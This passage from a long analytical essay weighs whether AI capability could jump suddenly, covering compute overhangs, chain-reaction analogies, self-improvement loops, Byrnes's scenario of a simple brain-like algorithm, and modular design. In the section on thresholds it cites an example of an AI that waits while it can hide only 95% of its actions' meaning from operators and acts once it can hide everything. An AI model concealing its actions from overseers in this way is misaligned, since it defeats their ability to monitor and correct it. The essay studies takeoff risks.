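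These models are tiny by current standards, and continuing a repeated sequence is a small skill. A frontier model learns many skills at different times. If an index covered 1,000 skills of equal weight and each appeared overnight, each would move the index by only 0.1% of its full range. A jump in general ability would need hundreds of skills to depend on the same pattern, or on several that happened to form together. The experiments do not rule that out, but they include no example of it.

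*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical study of deep learning, recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers use a continuous score where they can, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look for changes inside the model that come before the visible leap. The work on Pythia used a continuous score and found a mechanism, which makes it stronger evidence than most of the cases from 2022. The question is still open for large models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step, with no gradual improvement as the models grew. It also notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

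### Spending an overhang on an existing method

Even if capability rises smoothly with compute, it can jump when a developer suddenly uses much more compute. Suppose that training compute normally grows tenfold a year, the pace in Davidson's forecast, and that progress comes from compute alone. A developer that uses M times as much compute as the trend predicts then gains log₁₀ M years of progress. Using 100 times as much brings two years of progress at once. A ten-year jump would take ten billion times as much, and no developer could have that much compute unused.

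Smaller reserves are more believable. A company might normally use a tenth of its processors to train its largest model and the rest to serve customers and run experiments. If it put all of them into one model, it would gain about a year without any new component, though it would need a reason to give up the other work.

AI Impacts doubts that large hardware overhangs would last. If more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they came close to AGI, and it would be surprising if they had left such an easy improvement until the end. The opportunity would have to arise suddenly, most obviously through a new algorithm. This argument is convincing for developers who know what more compute would do, but weaker for those who expect little from it, as GPT-3's developers did on the Word in Context benchmark.

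Investors can also change their minds quickly. Davidson's model includes a "wakeup time", after which everybody recognises the importance of AI and spending on training grows as fast as munitions spending does in wartime. In the model, this changes the rate of growth but does not add a sudden jump in progress. Alexander thought the single wakeup time simplified a gradual process that had already begun in 2023.

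Christiano generally expects continuous progress, but he told Yudkowsky in 2021 that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. If developers who had held back only returned to the old trend, they would be catching up rather than jumping ahead of it, but people would still have little time to adapt.

### Criticality

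Christiano argued in 2018 that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work like that, and pointed to the difference between a nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one with a factor of 1.001. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another split. A pile that starts with N₀ neutrons has N₀kⁿ after n generations.

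| Generations | Neutrons at k = 0.999 | Neutrons at k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 999 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | about 22 million |

The two piles behave almost identically at first, but the reaction dies out in one and runs away in the other. Physicists built the first pile in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium, and Enrico Fermi calculated that k would reach one between the 56th layer and the 57th. The last layer needed no separate development and mattered because of the 56 layers already there. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* distinguishes this from the huge gain in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. Yudkowsky's comparison concerns the pile, which goes from nearly inert to highly reactive with a little more of the same material.

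Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the comparison to AI in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that at least one threshold lies behind the difference between chimpanzees and humans. They say a model three or four times larger than today's might cross one, or AI might first need a new architecture and a decade of research. Developers can easily increase size by that much. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI back, and that something could "click" once developers fix them. In that case, crossing the threshold would depend on a missing component.

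Crossing a threshold changes where a process ends up, but the process may still start slowly. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. Each generation lasts a small fraction of a second, so the pile soon becomes dangerous. If each generation were a month-long round of AI research, the loop's output would take 58 years to double at the same k. The speed depends on how far k is above one and how long each round takes.

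A small increase in a chain reaction's multiplication factor can make it grow much faster. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes how Fermi ran his pile at a factor of 1.0006, at which the neutrons double about every 1,155 generations. At 1.02, they would double every 35. If an unforeseen effect had pushed the factor that high before anyone could drop in the neutron-absorbing cadmium, the site would have become an exclusion zone.

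Developers would also see research speed up well before a research loop could sustain itself. If each improvement by human researchers leads AI to find k further improvements, and each of those leads to k more, the total is 1 + k + k² + ..., or 1/(1 − k) when k is below one. At k = 0.5, each human improvement eventually produces two improvements, counting itself. At 0.9 it produces ten, and at 0.99 a hundred, though most of the hundred would arrive only after many rounds. A sudden jump would require k to rise abruptly past one, the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, or the rounds to become very short.

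### Thresholds in what a capability is worth

A technology may improve gradually but become much more useful once it crosses a threshold, as when boats become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts argues that such a threshold need not cause a jump in value for money. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fired at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one just below that speed. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build one, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price.

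The reply covers only jumps in economic value, and AI Impacts accepts that the speed of guns might still jump. If speed had been rising by 10 metres a second each year, going from 100 to 500 metres a second would normally take 40 years. A new gun that did it after five years of development would be a 35-year jump, caused by concentrated spending. The manufacturers would probably have built slower prototypes that were not worth selling, so speed would have jumped in the guns on sale but risen more gradually in the workshops.

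Manufacturers can respond in this way only if they know that the threshold exists and roughly where it is, and if spending more would bring them closer to it. Those conditions are plausible for commercial thresholds, such as making an AI reliable enough to work without supervision. They fail for the thresholds that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, who stress that nobody knows what those thresholds are or how close AI is to them. Manufacturers won't pay extra to reach a threshold they don't know about, so the first system to cross it could bring a large gain without costing more than usual.

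Some thresholds depend on the AI's opponents. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that was certain of hiding everything would have reason to act. The AI's ability to conceal things might improve smoothly, but its behaviour would change all at once. Competition wouldn't prevent this, because no buyer is paying for the ability. However, the jump would be in events, and a measure of capability might show nothing unusual.

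Competition with people is a more familiar threshold. An AI might earn little while it is slightly worse than human workers, then replace them once it is slightly better. AI Impacts points out that people vary in skill and that how they compare with machines differs by task, so AI would overtake them at many different times. This argument is sound for the economy as a whole, but weaker for a single decisive job such as AI research, where one company could run many copies of the same system at once.

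### Self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any person at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. This process would need no separate component, because each machine would design the next. AI Impacts is sceptical because positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate everything else.

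The usual way to model such a loop is with an equation for the rate at which capability, A, improves:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k is a constant that sets the overall pace. When r is one, A grows exponentially. When r is below one, growth is slower than that. When r is above one, growth keeps accelerating, and on paper A reaches infinity at a finite date, although few if any researchers take that literally. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how models of a software explosion arrive at r. They let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Then

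r = 1 + λ − β

where λ is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is higher the faster new ideas become hard to find. The loop accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2, and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. The next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. The first thousandfold gain takes a little under six years and the second takes 17 months, but each doubling is only 13% shorter than the last, so no single step stands out. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.7, and the first three doublings take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months. A modest difference in how fast ideas run out decides whether there is an explosion, but the equation doesn't produce a jump in either case.

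Real self-improvement loops move in steps, however, because a developer has to train and test each new system before it can help build the next one. Forethought calls the length of each round the generation time and compares the process to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to notice. In AI, a round could last months or years.

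Growth towards infinity at a finite date requires the length of these rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If rounds cannot be shorter than some minimum, such growth is impossible, however much each round adds. In 2025, Eth and Davidson considered a loop in which AI repeatedly speeds up the training of its successors, but they did not suggest that it could go on indefinitely. Forethought notes that some loops take seconds, such as redesigning a harness, while improving the main training process takes months and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. It expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over the work, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off.

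Because capability advances in generations, a single new generation could be a large enough advance to count as a jump. Suppose a new system arrives every six months, starting from a capability of 1, and each new system's capability equals the previous system's capability plus its square. The values go 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The first step is one doubling, and the fourth is more than five. The fourth step would have taken about 2.7 years at the original pace but took half a year, so it is a jump of a little over two years. Forethought counts larger leaps between releases among the dangers of self-improvement, because they would leave society less chance to learn from weaker systems. A developer could get a jump this way, but smaller, growing leaps would come first. If each generation multiplied capability by the same factor, as in ordinary exponential growth, there would be no jump.

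Davidson forecast how much research labour AI might supply. He assumed that training the first AGI takes 10³² operations over four months, or about 10²⁵ a second. A tenth of the computers used for training could then run 100 million copies of it, at 10¹⁶ operations a second each. He estimated that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take about 4 million years of human research. With 100 million copies at work, he expected the first doubling to take about a month.

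That estimate assumes that the copies can divide the work among themselves and never have to wait for anything else. Davidson's full model includes bottlenecks, set by a parameter ρ, which he put at −0.5. Suppose research consists of two equally important kinds of task and AI can do only one of them. With ρ at −0.5, making that kind 100 times more plentiful raises total progress only about 3.3 times, and even unlimited AI labour would raise it only fourfold. Slow training runs and scarce chips are the most obvious bottlenecks. Alexander reported that Davidson's explosion disappears if bottlenecks are severe or extra researchers add very little, though he thought the values this would require did not fit what economists usually observe.

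AI already contributes to AI research. Forethought's examples include finding better methods for training networks, designing a faster way to multiply matrices, writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. These examples, which Forethought describes as minor cases of partial automation, show that the loop exists but not that it can sustain itself. Growth figures may not show whether it can, either. If a measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would be accelerating, but Forethought calculates that this pattern would never reach infinity at a finite date. Measurements of capability are also too rough to distinguish a loop just below a threshold from one just above it.

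The measure can even create the appearance of an explosion. If an AI goes from one failure in ten attempts to one in a thousand, its reliability rises from 90% to 99.9%, but the average time between failures rises a hundredfold. Forethought makes the same point about the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR based on the length of the tasks an AI can complete. The horizon could in principle become infinite if an AI performed every task in METR's set perfectly, but that AI might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or thinking of something new.

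Self-improvement could be dangerous without a jump. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, developers would make a decade of progress every year.

### Which routes are real exceptions

A sudden jump in AI capability does not require a component developed in isolation. A developer can cause one by putting an unusual amount of compute into an existing method, or by using a public technique that starts to help only when models reach a certain size. It can spend heavily to reach a valuable threshold, or cross one that nobody knew about. It can also improve its systems in rounds that each bring a larger gain than the last.

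Jumps from scaling, thresholds or self-improvement would probably be modest or come with some warning. Under the assumptions used here, using idle compute would add a year or two of progress, and large leaps from self-improvement would follow smaller ones. The jump from an unnoticed threshold is the hardest to bound, because nobody knows how much capability crossing it would add. Many of the reported leaps in language models are weaker examples of such jumps, because they look gradual when measured with a finer score. A self-improvement loop that speeds up smoothly and a field catching up after a pause would both feel sudden, but neither fits the definition of a jump.

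## Can a single late discovery cause a jump?

A jump could also come from one good idea, if the part that AI lacks is simple and works well soon after somebody thinks of it. Steven Byrnes made the fullest recent case for this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for an AI's leap from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. "Superintelligent" means much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field.

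### Byrnes's scenario

Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that their developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and research labour. His test of real AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people have done this, and in 2025 he judged that no AI came near it. He expects somebody to find a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, that could pass this test. Engineers would not have to adapt such an AI to each job, because it would learn the job itself, as a person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours of practice.

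Byrnes guesses that this AI would need about one consumer gaming card, both to run at human speed and to learn everything from scratch. He also estimates that training it would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. This roughly matches his compute estimate, since an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and ten of them would need 23 days. A gaming card is about ten times slower than an H100, so one card would need more than six years. Byrnes supposes that one card might take many months, which would require about ten times less compute.

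Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models come to automate AI research, puts the same transition at millions of person-years. Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years, which is also Byrnes's upper limit for the calendar time. At the lower limit, the AI passes both points in the same week, during a single training run. Until then, the new method would look like probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI with a few benchmark wins, some niche uses and a few enthusiasts. Its developers would probably not release a product before reaching superintelligence, because they would need little money for chips and could spend their time on easy improvements. The AI would not have to improve itself, and Byrnes says that if it did, this would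 only shorten an already short period.

He does not support all of these claims equally.

| Claim | Support that Byrnes gives |
|---|---|
| A simple, far more powerful learning algorithm exists | An argument from the human brain |
| Language models will never become superintelligent | None. He calls it his belief and expects the answer quite soon |
| Training could run on about one gaming card | A guess, which he defends in a separate essay |
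| 0 to 30 person-years from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence | Several arguments, though the number is a guess |
| 0 to 2 years on the calendar, probably with no product before the end | Follows mostly from the small amounts of compute and labour |
| The new kind of AI arrives in 5 to 25 years | A loose guess |

His belief that language models will reach a limit matters because, if they became superintelligent first, the new algorithm would come too late to cause the leap he describes. The frontier on Epoch AI's index was still rising steadily in September 2026, so nothing since 2025 looks like that limit. But an index built from tests cannot show whether a model could run a company for years without help.

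### What the human cortex proves

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells, and it learns to see, speak, move and reason. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the small human genome. Humans used one unmodified brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

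So a learning algorithm with these abilities exists, but nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do. Some come with simulations, but these are toy models with no practical use. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would let engineers build something that does what the cortex does.

This shows that the algorithm is possible, but not that AI still lacks it. One critic who replied to Byrnes cited Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist now working on AI, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The critic also noted that several network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but none does much better. He took this as a sign that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. If he is right, current models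 may already contain the simple core, and the remaining work is to make them bigger.

Another reader, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, suggested in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that language models instead lack anything like the brain's deeper regions, and that AGI will probably be a language model with extra parts. Those parts would be a missing gear, added late to a mature system. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to replace the language model. He doubts that the brain's other parts would help much, since AI researchers already know about its feedback loops and its ways of learning from reward, and use them where they are useful.

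A small genome does not make the algorithm easy to find, either. Byrnes himself says people have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem without solving it.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The lines leading to humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, which is a short time in evolution. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky infers that natural selection cannot have added very many genes since then, so a small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's must have brought ability in a huge number of fields at once. Our ancestors evolved to chip flint axes, make water pouches and outwit one another, and the resulting brain could also design a nuclear power plant.

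Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution did not select them for usefulness. The features of a technology that engineers work on improve more steadily than the ones nobody is working on, which often change suddenly. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants. It could not select for skills that would matter many generations later, and it acted mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. AI developers will select directly for usefulness, so Christiano expected it to grow smoothly.

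AI Impacts agrees that evolution was not selecting for the things people are good at. It thinks that selecting for them could probably produce minds like ours, though somewhat worse, in chimpanzee-sized brains. It also questions how much of human success comes from individual intelligence. People may have succeeded because language let them share inventions, in which case the jump was in what groups of people could do.

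Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because it gave a reason why AI might not follow evolution's path, but no reason to think that AI's own path would be smooth. He said evolution's results show that a very general mind is a small step from a much narrower one, whatever evolution was selecting for. For Christiano to be right, AI would have to miss that step for years while less general systems transformed the economy. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that designers would get a weak form of generality early, as Christiano argued, but he expected developers to give such an AI 100 times more compute at once. The AI might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

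Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, reduced Christiano's argument to two questions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Are there simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture? And will people continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs? Christiano's argument holds only if the answer to both is yes. If simple changes were available all along, evolution produced a jump only because it had not made them earlier, and developers who pursue every such change will not produce one. If no simple change would have helped until the rest of the brain was ready, the jump came from how minds work, and AI developers could see one too.

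Ngo thought the answer to the first question had a 50% chance of being yes, and the second a 30% chance. One reader pointed out that, if the two answers are independent, Christiano's argument has only about a 15% chance of holding, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff. Ngo answered that each further level of argument left him less sure that they were still arguing about the right thing.

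Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the first question. Some simple change obviously did turn an ape into a human, the reader argued, which seems to make it more likely that a simple change could transform an AI. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant a change that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. If the answer is yes in this sense, then evolution passed over an easy and gradual route.

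Ngo also considered why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave a 45% chance that evolution failed to select for it, because language is useless to a lone speaker and listeners have to worry about lies. He gave 15% to cultural skills being complicated and needing other mental skills first, and 40% to culture having little benefit until an animal can copy others accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the first mistake comes, on average, at learner number 1/(1 − p), which is the 10th learner at 90% accuracy, the 20th at 95% and the 100th at 99%. A modest improvement in copying can therefore make knowledge last much longer. One reader objected that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so each skill might become teachable abruptly while the number of teachable skills rises gradually.

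Ngo thought that developers could easily overlook something simple. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such networks. He also doubted that anybody who had never seen an example of culture would have predicted that chimpanzees would gain a lot from it. AI developers make only the broad design choices, while training settles the details, so they understand their systems less well than other engineers understand theirs.

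An idea can become more valuable while developers overlook it. Ngo distinguished ideas that replace compute from ideas that work better with more of it. An idea that saves a fixed 90% of the compute reduces compute needs by a factor of ten whenever somebody finds it. An idea whose advantage grows with scale gives a bigger jump the later somebody finds it. According to Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the transformer is of this second kind because its lead over the type of network it replaced widens as models grow.

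One of Ngo's critics replied that even developers who searched as blindly as evolution would make smooth progress in usefulness if they always kept the most useful system. Progress can look sudden in a trait they were not selecting for. For example, if a physicist learns advanced algebra very quickly after years of physics, the progress looks sudden only because the physicist had not been trying to learn algebra before. Ngo's essay partly answers this objection. Developers may be unable to select directly for the ability they want, and may instead train on whatever they can measure and hope that the skills carry over. GPT-3's wide range of skills, for example, came from training it to predict text.

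Other critics, including Quintin Pope in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, think the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. A reply to *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, an essay that relies on the chimpanzee comparison, describes one such cause. An animal's brain takes billions of learning steps in a lifetime for every step evolution takes, and all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Human culture preserved some of it. On this account, the sudden gain came from no longer losing all of this learning, and developers do not discard AI training in the same way.

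This is the best reason to doubt that the human case carries over, but one parallel is possible. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that poor memory and an inability to keep learning hold AI back, a method that let models keep what they learn while working could do for AI some of what culture did for people.

### Would somebody have found it already?

Byrnes grants part of an objection he associates with Christiano, that a simple idea for making AI vastly more powerful would be worth a fortune, so it is odd that nobody has it. He agrees that very valuable breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare, but he gives wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 as examples. He adds nuclear chain reactions with some hesitation, since they had to wait for advances in physics. He suggests that a gap in scientific understanding could be holding up the next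 kind of AI in the same way.

The wheeled suitcase and the torpedo bat are poor comparisons for AI because nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them, and neither greatly increased what people could do. They show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, but not that finding one causes a jump in capability.

Byrnes also points to mathematics, where many people search hard. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, remains unproved despite a long-standing $1 million prize. Many proofs are short and elegant once found. In statistics, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These are closer comparisons, because the searchers wanted the answer and failed for lack of insight. A simple answer can take a long time to find, though nobody knows whether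 the Riemann hypothesis has a simple proof.

AI Impacts discusses the same idea as the "one algorithm" argument. If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might discover it in one or a few steps, and each step would be a huge advance because intelligence is so valuable. The group lists three reasons somebody might believe this: human intelligence evolved quickly, the mental moves needed to play Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires, and deep learning might already be the one algorithm. In that last case, deep learning needs only more hardware and some adjustment, and progress would probably be continuous.

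AI Impacts answers that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare, so simple inventions can't often cause them. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all those other inventions needs a strong reason. The group says it would change its mind if it saw evidence both that intelligence is exceptionally simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes argues for the first from the cortex and the genome, but his list of late inventions isn't evidence for the second.

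Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar disagreement over whether general AI depends on a "secret sauce", or key insight. Christiano said such insights seem uncommon in the history of technology, and that AI applications have depended on them relatively little. Yudkowsky offered AI counterexamples, including the transformer for predicting text, and returned to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

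### How good would the first version be?

Even an idea that nobody has had yet could have gradual effects if its first versions work poorly and people use them anyway. This is the main argument in AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a weaker form of the new AI to come first, and developers to combine it with language models. He also expects somebody to use a large cluster of chips to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He argues that AI with a simple core wouldn't necessarily be developed quickly, because the main ideas behind language models would fit into a 30-page guide but took many years to work out.

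Byrnes argues that the kind of AI he describes would have no long useful phase before it became superintelligent. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but naturally limits them to what people already know. His AI would be more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It would have to work its way up to human understanding, and any obstacle that could stop it there would already have stopped it earlier. It could then improve by running faster, using more neurons and making copies that share what they learn. If researchers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which he calls a neuroscience overhang.

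Greenblatt answered that developers could mix imitation into almost any method to get useful results earlier. Byrnes doubted it. He noted that people say "huh?" when they don't understand a remark, and argued that a brain module that made them repeat the remark instead would get in the way of understanding. He compared language models to the Go programs that preceded DeepMind's AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison works against Byrnes, because it implies that language models will do a large share of human work before the new kind of AI overtakes them.

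Greenblatt used the Go programs to estimate how much more compute AI might need to go from skilled human ability to strongly superhuman ability. He measured skill in standard deviations among human players, placing a skilled player 2 above the middle and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so he estimated that going from 2 to 7.5 took 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects future AI that has reached the level of the best humans to gain only about 1.2 for each tenfold increase. If that rate applied to the whole gain from 2 to 7.5, it would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

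Whether a 38,000-fold increase in hardware is a barrier depends on how much the first skilled-human AI needs. If it runs on one gaming card, as Byrnes supposes, a large data centre already holds enough chips for the whole increase at once. If it needs a whole data centre, nobody could quickly build another 38,000 of them, and the increase would take years or have to wait for better algorithms. The sudden version of the scenario therefore depends heavily on the one-card estimate, which Byrnes leaves to another essay.

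Byrnes returned to the labour estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would reduce it about 4,000-fold over eight years. Byrnes thinks most of this comes from counting the transformer's growing advantage as fresh progress. He puts all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than tenfold. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and costs about 600 times less to train. He attributed a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better training data.

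If researchers approach a method's limit this quickly, a new method would not stay crude for long. But Byrnes's tenfold figure leaves out several things that made language models useful, including better data, ways of handling long documents, and training models to reason before they answer. He expects that the kind of AI he envisions won't depend on training data the way language models do. He also says he has no experience training language models and that the comparison is weak evidence either way.

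A commenter defended the gradual view by arguing that evolution can keep only changes that help an animal straight away, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts, perhaps 20, that were each useful when added. On this view, an AI with only a few of the parts might be an unskilled or very expensive AGI. The commenter conceded that one part could still account for most of the value. Another reader replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in that position, while those who work by trial and error and keep whatever helps would be more like evolution.

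Scott Alexander thinks that even a completely new kind of AI need not break the trend. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he estimates that if the last discovery came t years ago, the chance that the next comes within s years is s/(t + s). The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For something as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the corresponding periods are 16 years and about five. He expects frontier developers to ignore new paradigms while language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then resume from where it had stopped at about the same speed.

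His forecast fits a case where a new method is only slightly better than language models when developers turn to it. He also expects developers to quickly give any promising idea a frontier amount of compute, because they have already built the data centres. If an idea made far better use of those data centres, progress would not have to resume at the old speed.

### An isolated idea and a mature part

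Byrnes says that the path to AGI runs through researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code. They work outside the main line of AI research, but that alone isn't isolated development, because most of them have not developed anything to a high standard. They have an isolated idea, which frontier developers could read about and try but mostly don't, because language models can already do everything it does.

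An overlooked idea can cause a jump only if somebody improves it before the leading systems adopt it, or if it needs very little improvement, because an idea can sit unused for decades without getting any better. A developer who adopts a mature component gets years of improvements at once.

The amount of labour required determines which of these is possible for a small group. At 30 person-years, 15 people can finish in two years and few outsiders need notice. At 3,000 person-years, 15 people would need 200 years, and finishing in two years would require 1,500 researchers. An effort of that size would resemble a frontier developer, with investors who want products along the way.

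Byrnes's small group does work in isolation, but only for the last 0 to 30 person-years, and the leap does not depend on who does the work. It would be just as large if researchers inside Google found the same algorithm and improved it in a side project for a year. If a single training run were enough, there would be no separate period of improvement. A single late discovery can therefore cause a jump without a long period of isolated development, provided that the crude versions are nearly useless and the good version follows quickly.

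A late discovery might cause a jump even if it were published. Byrnes thinks that publication would make the takeoff even sharper, because tens of thousands of people and organisations would have enough computing power to train a superintelligence. On Greenblatt's assumptions, publication would make the takeoff more gradual, because frontier developers would adopt the crude version early and combine it with their language models. Progress might then speed up without any single leap.

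## Can parts of an AI system be built apart and joined late?

Greenblatt expects developers to combine a new kind of AI with their language models, which assumes that the two would fit together. Some parts of a machine work in almost any system, but others work only after engineers adjust everything around them. If integrating the new AI takes years, developers will improve the old system in the meantime and release partly working versions of the new one, so the gain will be gradual.

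### How closely parts depend on one another

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon (1962) compared two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. That estimate leaves out the parts in groups that Hora finishes without interruption, and counting them lowers the ratio to about 2,000.

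Simon concluded that complex things develop much faster when they can pass through stable intermediate forms. Those forms don't have to be useful. Hora, the watchmaker in Simon's parable, assembles each watch from ten large groups of parts, and the watch can't tell the time until he adds the tenth. Building in groups makes it practical to develop parts separately while still allowing a sudden jump at the end.

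Simon used the term "nearly decomposable" for systems whose parts affect one another weakly but not negligibly. Engineers call such a design modular. Each part has an interface, a fixed set of rules for how it connects to the others, and people can improve the part's internals without changing the other parts.

Another of his examples shows why the strength of the connections matters. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a thief who tries combinations at random needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500. Tightly connected parts are like the safe without the fault, because nobody can tell whether one part is right until all the others are.

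For an AI developer, an attempt may be a whole training run. Suppose a new component and three existing parts each have ten plausible settings. The developer can tune them one at a time in 40 runs if the best setting for each doesn't depend on the others, but has 10,000 combinations to search if it does. That many full-size runs would be too expensive, so developers search with small models and hope that the best settings also work for large ones.

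Two parts can need each other to work and still be designed separately. A car will not start without a battery, but car makers and battery makers can work in different countries once they agree on the voltage, size and terminals. A jump from isolated development needs a component like the battery. If the rest of the system worked well without the component, adding it would help little, and if the rest had to follow the component's exact design, nobody could have finished the rest first.

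The connections can also improve while the parts stay the same. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, separated knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together. Replacing a telephone's rotary dial with a digital one changes a component but not the connections. Turning a ceiling fan into a portable fan keeps the blades and motor but changes how they fit together, which Henderson and Clark called an architectural innovation. By "architecture" they meant the layout of a whole product, whereas AI researchers use the word for the design of a neural network.

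"Architectural Innovation" (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes companies that made machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon. In 1973 Kasper Instruments had about half the market for machines that pressed the pattern against the silicon, and it began to offer models that could leave a tiny gap between the two. Customers rarely used the gap, because Kasper had treated it as an extra feature and had not adjusted the rest of the machine to suit it. Canon made that adjustment and won the market, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

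Henderson and Clark argued that established firms find it hard to recognise changes in how a product's parts connect, because they have organised their staff and routines around the old connections. Frontier AI developers could have the same weakness. An outsider might leap ahead by connecting familiar parts better, without anyone having developed a new component.

### An AI system, part by part

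The parts of a present-day AI system differ greatly in how easily people can develop them separately and join them late.

| Part | Can people develop it without the other parts? | Can they add it to a finished model? | What joining it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes, on small models | Rarely | Usually a new pretraining run |
| Pretraining data | Yes | Partly, by training further | From a small fraction of a run to a whole one |
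| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | The tasks and methods, but not the resulting skills | Yes | Another round of training for every new model |
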